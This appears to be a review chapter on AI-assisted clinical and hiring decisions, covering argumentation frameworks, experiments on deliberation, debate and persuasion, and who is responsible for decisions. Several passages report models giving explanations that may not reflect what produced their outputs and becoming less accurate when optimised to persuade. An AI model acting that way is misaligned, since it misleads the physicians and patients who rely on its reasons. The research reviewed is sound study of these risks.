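*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations of themselves are unlikely to be real introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these explanations still help predict what a model will do. More reasoning brought little improvement, with a small upward trend for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2.

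A defender of ArgLLMs can reply that hidden influences on the model don't matter, because the verdict comes from the framework and the physician can judge "he bled last year" on its merits, whatever led the model to write it. This reply works for arguments she can check against a source, but ArgLLMs provide no sources, since they rely on information already in the model. ArgEval records which guideline passages mention each treatment, which narrows her search, but it does not show which passage supports which argument.

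The reply works less well for scores, because a score of 0.9 alone gives her nothing to check. *ARGORA* (2026) describes a system that averages separate ratings for relevance, evidence and logic, so a user could at least see which rating was too high. But the ratings also come from a model, and manual checks often found arguments that proposed an answer with hardly any reasons.

The formula can also give scores a meaning that users would not expect. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system in which an argument that nothing attacks or supports ends with a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, depending on its base score. Even an argument with a base score of 0 ends with a strength of 0.50. The paper warns that these strengths are for comparing arguments and are not calibrated probabilities. A physician who read 0.73 as a 73% chance that an argument was right would be mistaken,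 even though the entire calculation was visible.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because the physician sees nothing on the screen to dispute. The clinic could look for them by adding known contraindications to test records and counting how often the model turns them into arguments. It could also have several models write arguments about the same patient and show the physician any serious objection that only one of them raised.

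## Whether arguing with a machine improves decisions

Setting out the case for and against the anticoagulant helps the man only if it leads the physician to a better decision. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments in which people argued with an AI, or weighed arguments it had written, before deciding. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, not professionals.

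### Arguing over each part of a case

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for predicting whether an applicant will get into a graduate programme. The user first sets a slider for each part of the application, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how much it helps or hurts the applicant's chances. The assistant then shows its own sliders and starts a conversation about the parts where the two differ most. Both can revise their sliders, and each set adds up to an overall prediction. A language model handles the conversation, and a separate model trained on admissions data makes the assistant's predictions.

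The assistant revises its view of each part by a formula:

new view = (c × its old view + s × the user's view) ÷ (c + s)

Here c is the assistant's certainty and s is its rating of the strength of the user's argument. If the two are equal, the assistant moves halfway. A weak argument moves it less, but no argument can make it more confident in its own view. Of the 48 people who used the assistant, 13 were unsure why or how it had changed its position.

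The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had been admitted to a graduate programme. Each judged four applicants, whose cases were chosen to be so hard that the AI was right only half the time. One group used the assistant, a second made a prediction and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and a third worked alone.

| | Deliberation | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
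| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Over-reliance | 47% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

Deliberation significantly improved accuracy over the explained recommendation, but not over working alone, which took 23 seconds. People who deliberated hardly moved towards the AI's advice, with a median weight of advice of 0.085, against 0.54 for those who saw the explained recommendation. The AI was right half the time, so ignoring it did little harm, and the experiment therefore suited a method that makes people more sceptical.

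The effect of deliberation on accuracy depends on the AI's error rate. Deliberation cut over-reliance by 18 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 3, although the second difference was not significant. By a rough calculation, if those rates stayed the same with a better AI, the gain in accuracy would disappear once the AI was right about 86% of the time. The rates would probably change, and Ma and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for an accurate AI.

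It is also unclear how much the arguing itself contributed, because only the deliberation group had to give a view on every part of the application. But the conversations show people finding real faults. Of the 48 participants, 15 noticed that the AI counted being from Asia against an applicant.

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Khatib, 2026) presents an interface in which a user discusses a question with several language models. A moderator program assigns roles and turns, and the interface summarises agreements and open questions and maps the arguments. Participants in a user study found it easy to use and said it broadened their perspective. These ratings don't measure whether people reached better decisions or noticed false arguments. In the admissions experiment, people who saw recommendations with explanations were more confident than those working alone, but no more accurate. Those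 who deliberated were more accurate than those who saw the explained recommendations, but trusted the AI less.

### Weighing evidence for and against

Le and colleagues tested Evaluative AI, Miller's alternative to recommendations, with 302 people who estimated whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. The researchers measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and the actual outcomes, so a lower score is better.

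| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and the evidence behind it | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Only the evidence behind it | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

The group that saw the evidence on every price scored best, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. But for one house the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and all the participants followed it. The evidence for and against each price came from the same model, so the evidence against the wrong price did not protect participants when the model was mistaken.

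In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.230 for people who could open the evidence, 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, but these differences were not statistically significant. Opening the evidence was optional, and only 63% of the group that could do so looked at both sides every time. That group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the other two groups.

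The two experiments may have had different results because Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically. Their model was also wrong more often, in half the cases rather than about a quarter, so there was more over-reliance to prevent.

AI can also change how people decide without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with a recommendation, with evidence but no recommendation, and with no AI. However, people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. This effect remained when they could also explore alternative interpretations, and people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People who saw only the evidence kept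 roughly the same standard as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

A lower standard of evidence is not always worse. People in this experiment started out cautious, so they missed themes that were there. For the physician, it would matter whether the lower standard made her more willing to prescribe a drug that could cause a bleed or more willing to investigate a possible bleed.

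### Hearing two AI systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but short debates without such an advantage did not help.

Two newer studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one adviser. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across several formats on questions about little-known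 technologies. About half started with a false belief about the technology.

| Study and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 study shows the danger of hearing one side most clearly. When people began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9% of debates. For sceptics, debate had no significant advantage over the adviser.

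The 16-point gain in the technology study overstates the benefit of debate, because that group started below 50% and random guessing would have produced half the gain. The percentages imply 53 correct answers from 92 people, which guessing could plausibly produce. But another group read the same kind of debate and improved from 52% to 63%, so debate probably did help. Those people then discussed the question with one another, which did not improve their accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues instead combined individual answers into group votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. A hospital that wants several doctors to consider a difficult case might therefore do better to collect their votes separately than to hold a meeting.

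In both studies, the single adviser argued for a wrong answer about half the time. A hospital would not buy software that was wrong that often, so the comparison is harsh. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made a more realistic comparison. They gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually right, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers.

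People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so after about seven minutes per question, people who read the arguments were no more accurate than if they had copied its answer. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, where the physician most needs help. But people who read them also gave less accurate probabilities.

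### Persuasion without truth

An argument can persuade people without making their decisions more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive written case for it. These explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

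Experiments on political persuasion have been much larger. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with language models instructed to change their views. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

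Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and apparently not because some of those claims were false. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. This is still a problem for a person who cannot check the claims, because false claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones.

The maker of a clinic's software is unlikely to tell it to persuade physicians, but could produce a similar effect by accident. In the same study, open models became more persuasive and slightly less accurate when researchers selected the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. A company that rewarded its software for getting doctors to accept its recommendations would be selecting for much the same thing.

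Even people skilled in argument can be less persuasive than AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI systems wrote 294. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had since had extra coaching.

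Arguments can also change decisions about values. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI counterarguments led some people to reverse their judgements on moral dilemmas with no correct answer. Reversals were more common among people who were unsure of their judgement or found the dilemma difficult. The woman choosing between chemotherapy and comfort care may be in that position. A counterargument could help her notice something she cares about, or it could wear her down, and an accuracy score cannot distinguish the two.

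### When a second side protects the person

A convincing argument is good evidence only if convincing arguments are easier to make for true answers than for false ones. To use invented figures, suppose the physician thinks two answers equally likely, and a skilled advocate can make a convincing case for the true one 90% of the time and for the false one 80% of the time. Hearing a convincing case for one answer raises the chance that it is true only from 50% to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Now suppose an opponent can point to entries in the record, so that a false case stays convincing only 20% of the time, while a true one still convinces her 90% of the time. If a case still convinces her after the opponent has replied, the chance that it is true is 82% (0.9 ÷ 1.1). An opponent therefore helps only if the replies weaken false cases more often than true ones.

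The opponent can do this only if the physician can check the reply. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that checking can matter a lot, even when explanations are one-sided. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and had about 80 participants, judging by its statistics. Those who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer and 60% for the model alone. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test the reasoning. The cases of students and earners in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues did not, since a student's profile cannot establish whether the student passed.

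If one software agent argues for the anticoagulant and another argues against it, the opposing agent could protect the man by linking to the entry about his second bleed. It could not link to that entry if both agents worked from a summary that left the bleed out, much as the house-price evidence failed when the model behind it was wrong. Giving each agent separate access to the full record would reduce that risk.

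Another danger is that the physician may be swayed by quantity if one agent makes twenty claims and the other makes three. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters and told them to keep each turn to 100 words, which removes most of this advantage. A word limit would also help when the physician is one of the debaters, since she cannot write as fast as the software.

Even a fair debate can do harm when one answer is already well supported, because someone has to make the best case for the other answer. A good case for a possibility with a 2% chance of being right may make the two answers look equally likely. The clinic could reduce this risk by telling the physician how often the software has been right in similar cases.

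### What the arguing costs

Arguing usually takes longer than reading a recommendation. In the admissions experiment, deliberation took about 200 seconds more per decision and produced about 7 more correct decisions in every 100. That is roughly 46 extra minutes for each additional correct decision. The debates about COVID-19 claims took about 11 minutes each.

Spending nearly an hour to avoid a fatal bleed is reasonable, but few clinics could spend that long on every routine refill. Ma and colleagues suggest that deliberation is unnecessary when either party is very good at the task. A clinic could reserve it for serious decisions on which the physician and the software disagree. The physician would have to record her own view before seeing the software's, and the rule would miss cases in which both had overlooked the same bleeding risk.

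Effort may be less of an obstacle. Neither the admissions experiment nor the one on incomes found a significant difference in how demanding the work seemed to participants. But people who deliberated were less satisfied than those who worked alone, and many in the income experiment skipped evidence that was one click away. Busy staff might skip it more often.

### Free conversation and formal frameworks

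None of the experiments that measured accuracy used an argumentation framework; their debates and explanations were ordinary text. The admissions assistant recalculated a total when someone moved a slider, but it had no attacks or supports between arguments. In the house-price experiment, participants could not dispute the weight of a piece of evidence and have the result recalculated. ARGSBASE draws argument maps, but its study reports users' impressions, not accuracy. Yin and colleagues offer a research agenda, not a test with users.

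The results may not carry over in either direction. In a framework, the physician can see that ten claims all depend on one laboratory result, which is easy to miss in a fluent conversation. But many weak arguments in a framework can also add up to a strong one. Under DF-QuAD, ten supporters with a strength of 0.2 each have a combined strength of 0.89, almost as much as one excellent argument. The physician would have to notice that they were weak or repetitive and correct them one by one.

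Researchers could test whether the framework itself helps by giving one group of doctors arguments as plain text and another group the same arguments in a framework they can edit. Some of the arguments should be false, and some important objections should be missing. A third group should see only the recommendation, because doctors might do just as well by accepting it.

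## Whether exchanging reasons makes the human answerable

Even if arguing with the software does not make the physician more accurate, it may let her tell the man's family more than that the software recommended the drug. Baum and colleagues argue further that a person often cannot be responsible for a decision made with a system's help unless she has the system's reasons. By responsibility they mean accountability, which concerns when others can fairly blame her. They add in a note that the same reasons also allow her to be answerable, because she can cite what she thought justified the decision.

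### The argument for giving reasons

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When an AI-supported decision wrongs someone, there should be a person whom the victim can fairly blame.
2. That person often has to be a human in the loop.
3. A person is responsible for an act only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter.
4. Without the system's reasons, a human in the loop is often not in that position.
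5. So the victim can often blame someone fairly only if the human in the loop has the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues want someone to be open to blame partly because people who expect blame are likely to take more care, and partly because they think justice requires it. They compare April, a Black woman whom a biased hiring system rejects, with Berta, whom a natural disaster harms. If there is a responsibility gap, neither woman has anyone to blame. But people built, bought and used the system that harmed April, so it seems she should have someone to blame. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking, but that result bears only on the empirical claim about care, not on the claim about justice.

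Developers and buyers could take the blame instead, but they may have good excuses. So many people may have contributed to the system that nobody can work out whose contribution mattered. They may all have tested it properly and still missed a bias that affects only people with a rare combination of traits. Or it may be the least biased system anyone could build, in which case releasing it was right even though it sometimes discriminates.

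The excuse about the least biased system may also apply to the human in the loop. If the system discriminates less than people do, a manager who follows it may be doing the right thing too. The difference is that he can look at each recommendation before it takes effect, but that helps only if he can see what is wrong with it.

Baum and colleagues accept that some decisions should stay automated. A self-driving car may have no time to hand over a decision and explain it, and a film recommendation matters too little to justify the effort.

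### Herbert's disagreement with the system

The story of Herbert, the hiring manager, has several versions. In the fully automated one, the system ranks April last and no human rejects her. In another, Herbert rejects her on the system's advice and cannot know that he is discriminating. In the most difficult version, he disagrees with the system.

In that version, the system puts April in its top ten but not among the three applicants it recommends keeping. Herbert has already read the ten applications and put her in his own top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. These are good reasons to hire her but not conclusive ones, so he could reasonably change his mind. The system gives no reasons for leaving her out. It may have a bug, or a bias against women of colour. Or it may have detected that people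 with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would turn his reasons for hiring her into a reason not to.

Herbert can still keep April in the running or drop her, and he knows which he is doing. But he cannot tell whether dropping her would wrong her, or whether keeping her would harm the company. Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary and that he is not directly responsible for it. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know which choice to make.

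This conclusion may be too strong. Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could go by past performance if either he or the system had a clearly better record. But they reply that the records may be equally good, and that success in hiring is hard to measure. A company never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Diagnosis is different, because doctors often learn what the patient had. A generalist who defers to a far more accurate machine on a hard case is not choosing arbitrarily, even if the machine gives no reasons. Herbert could also keep April as a fourth candidate and hold one more interview, an option missing from the example.

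Baum and colleagues argue that a system that helps only when it agrees with Herbert is pointless, because he would have made the same decision without it. This is their answer to the objection that he and the system will usually agree. Agreement could still save him a second look at an application, but the system can correct his mistakes only when they disagree.

### What the reasons have to show

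To resolve the disagreement, Herbert has to find out what it is about. It may be about a fact, which he can check. For example, he may believe that April has more experience than the other applicants, while the system's data show that she has less. Or it may be about how the facts bear on the decision, which Baum and colleagues call a disagreement of relation. The same fact may count for April in his assessment and against her in the system's, have a different weight in each, or cancel some other reason in only one of them.

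In their example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the school. In the system's assessment, the bribe cancels Yale as a reason to hire her and also counts against her integrity. Herbert, a man of low moral character, agrees that Yale is no longer a reason to hire her but thinks her rich, well-connected family would make her an asset. If the system explained only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had cancelled a reason to hire her, counted against her, or both.

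Baum and colleagues suggest that argumentation frameworks might be a good way to present such reasons. A framework can represent the distinction Herbert needs, because an attack on the argument from Yale cancels that argument, while an attack on hiring April counts against her directly. The same question arose with the kidney result, which could attack either *the drug works* or *prescribe*. If Herbert sees all this and still hires April for her family's connections, he is responsible for a bad decision because the system showed him the reasons.

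The reasons may also reveal discrimination. In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, Eva Schmidt, one of the four philosophers behind the argument, describes an explanation that names the applicant's race and gender. A recruiter who follows that recommendation knows he is discriminating. Few real systems would be so obvious, so the original paper also includes an explanation that cites April's university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert may recognise a historically Black university and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and then check how the system rated similar candidates. If he has never learned that such details can stand in for race, he may not notice the problem. Whoever should have prepared him for the job may then be indirectly responsible.

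### Authority and capacity to object

Suppose Herbert does become suspicious, but he needs a director's consent to overrule a ranking and has forty more to approve by lunch. He may know enough to be blamed and still be unable to stop the discrimination. An operator answerable for a decision therefore needs access to the relevant reasons, the authority to act on them, and the time and skill to do so. Together, these amount to contestability for the operator. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make a related point about knowledge in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for machine claims they could not vouch for.

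How much authority Herbert needs depends on what he has found. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. The paper is about the people affected by decisions, but the distinction is useful for operators too. April's postcode should be enough for Herbert to pause her rejection, though it does not prove that the system discriminated.

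Explanations of a model seldom justify more than a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that asking for more money would have improved her chances. That suggests the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but it may still have been right to reject her. They identify three kinds of evidence that do justify overturning a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Each could arise in the physician's clinic:

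| Evidence | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|
| Equally well-supported models disagree about the case | One model recommends the anticoagulant and another recommends waiting |
| The system used incorrect information, and correcting it changes the result | The laboratory value came from another patient's file |
| The system neglected evidence that would reverse the decision | The man had a second bleed |

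The physician could not find the second bleed just by reading the software's reasons, because it was not among them. She would also need the man's record and time to read it. Baum and colleagues' requirement is therefore too narrow if it covers only the system's reasons, although they do expect the human to add her own.

### Whether explanations move the blame

Explanations could also make people blame the wrong party. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons behind what someone did. An algorithm that gives reasons for a decision afterwards may look as if it acted on them, so people may blame it and overlook its developers.

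They also worry about the people the decision affects. If a bank tells an applicant that she had too little collateral, the refusal may seem within her control, even though she had no say in the rule and may have no way to get more. Users such as Herbert may also absorb blame because they are closest to the harm, as in a moral crumple zone.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested part of this argument. In its first study, 209 people read about a company whose AI system rejected Taylor, a software developer. The system's decision came with no explanation, with the explanation that Taylor lacked experience, or with the explanation that she was rejected because she was a woman. The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed the system, its developer or the company. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and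 the company but not for the system.

In a second study, 406 people read about a hospital system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. The system's developer again received the most blame when the explanation was sexist. The hospital's blame depended more on whether the woman died.

These results are evidence against the fear that explanations turn the system into a scapegoat. They also provide little evidence that explanations help people hold humans responsible, because only the discriminatory content made a clear difference. However, the first study was large enough to detect only medium or large effects reliably. In addition, the systems made the decisions themselves, the "users" were organisations, and participants did not rate Taylor's own blame. The studies therefore do not show whether an exchange of reasons would shift blame onto Herbert or April.

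The mock trials of radiologists are closer to Herbert's position. Jurors were harsher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. They might be harsher still if the radiologist had read and rejected a written argument from the AI, though the radiologist could also use the record to show good grounds for rejecting it.

### Reasons that did not produce the recommendation

Baum and colleagues require an explanation to give the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, though they allow simplified approximations. A language model's account of its own choices may not meet that standard, even when a framework computes the verdict from the model's arguments.

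This matters less when the physician can check a reason against the man's record. A greater risk for Herbert is a reason that is true but did not produce the recommendation. Suppose the system marks April down for her race and then writes that she has less management experience than another applicant. Herbert confirms this and rejects her. The reason is respectable, but the system may have ignored the same weakness in a white applicant. He could discover this by comparing the objections across candidates, but not by examining April's case alone.

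### What a record of arguments proves

Suppose the physician approves the anticoagulant three seconds after the recommendation appears. When the family asks why, she reads them the arguments the software saved. The arguments may be good, but she prescribed the drug because the software recommended it, without considering them.

Sparrow and Flenady would regard "the machine said so" as an excuse rather than a justification, a distinction they take from the philosopher John McDowell. They accept that someone could justify relying on a machine by showing that it has been reliable, even without fully explaining how it works. The physician could honestly give the family that answer, but she could also use the saved arguments to give a more impressive one that isn't true.

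The clinic may also benefit from the record. Its log shows that the bleeding objection was on her screen when she approved the drug, and its lawyers could cite this as proof that the clinic informed her. The log may not show that the objection was one of thirty or that she had twenty seconds. Lima and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that companies can use explanations for "ethics washing", meaning superficial ethical measures that help them avoid regulation. Companies can also use explanations to make the algorithm or the person affected appear responsible for a decision.

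A more useful record would include the physician's reasoning before she saw the software's arguments, the arguments she then relied on, and the time she had. She could still fill it in carelessly, but the family could at least compare her later explanation with what she wrote that day and see whether the clinic had given her a fair chance to think.

### Who answers for each part of the record

Baum and colleagues, like Sparrow and Flenady, discuss a system's recommendations and outputs in general. Their accounts only partly settle who should answer for the separate parts of a decision reached through argument.

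Sparrow and Flenady's account applies most directly to *an argument that the model wrote*. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who makes a claim takes responsibility for justifying it. A parrot that squawks "that is red" whenever it sees something red may reliably indicate red things, but it has not made a claim. When a model writes "the ulcer has healed", nobody has claimed this until a person vouches for it. A manufacturer or regulator might vouch for the model's general reliability. It seems to follow that the physician vouches for a particular argument if she relies on it and could have checked it, but need not answer in the same way for every other argument on the screen. Sparrow and Flenady do not discuss such cases.

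For *a base score that nobody checked*, the answer is an inference from Baum and colleagues' condition on knowledge. Suppose the software hides its scores, and one of them makes the man's kidney failure count for very little. The physician knows she is prescribing the drug, but she is not in a position to know she is discounting his kidney failure. The maker and the clinic should answer for that score, because they could have tested it before anyone used it. If the software shows her that a small change to the score would reverse the recommendation, she has a reason to examine it and shares the responsibility. If the score also reflects how much a bleed matters compared with a stroke, someone has to endorse that judgement as well as test the score, or the gap that Zeiser described remains.

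The human is more clearly responsible for *an objection that she left out*. Baum and colleagues say that a crucial part of the human's role is to add reasons the system lacks. If the physician knows that the man often forgets his tablets and leaves this out because it would weaken her case, she should answer for the omission. She should also answer for it if she forgot to enter it, though she may deserve less blame. If the software had no place to record it, the maker should answer too. The clinic should be careful about asking the man to complete the list himself. If he does not mention his second bleed, the record may make him seem responsible for an omission whose importance he could not have understood. Lima and colleagues feared this kind of shift in responsibility.

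Sparrow and Flenady's comparison with common law is useful for *an edit that changes later cases*, although they apply it to society's standards for relying on machines. A judge who departs from precedent has to justify the decision to future judges, who can reverse it. Similarly, a physician who lowers the weight of old ulcers for all future patients should have to give her reasons to the doctors who will use the framework after her. The hospital should answer for approving the edit and checking its effects.

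A later judge can read the earlier judgment, but a later physician may see only a score of 0.4 and not know that it used to be 0.8. She can fairly be held answerable for relying on the new score only if the software shows her who changed it and why, and lets her restore the old score for her own patient.
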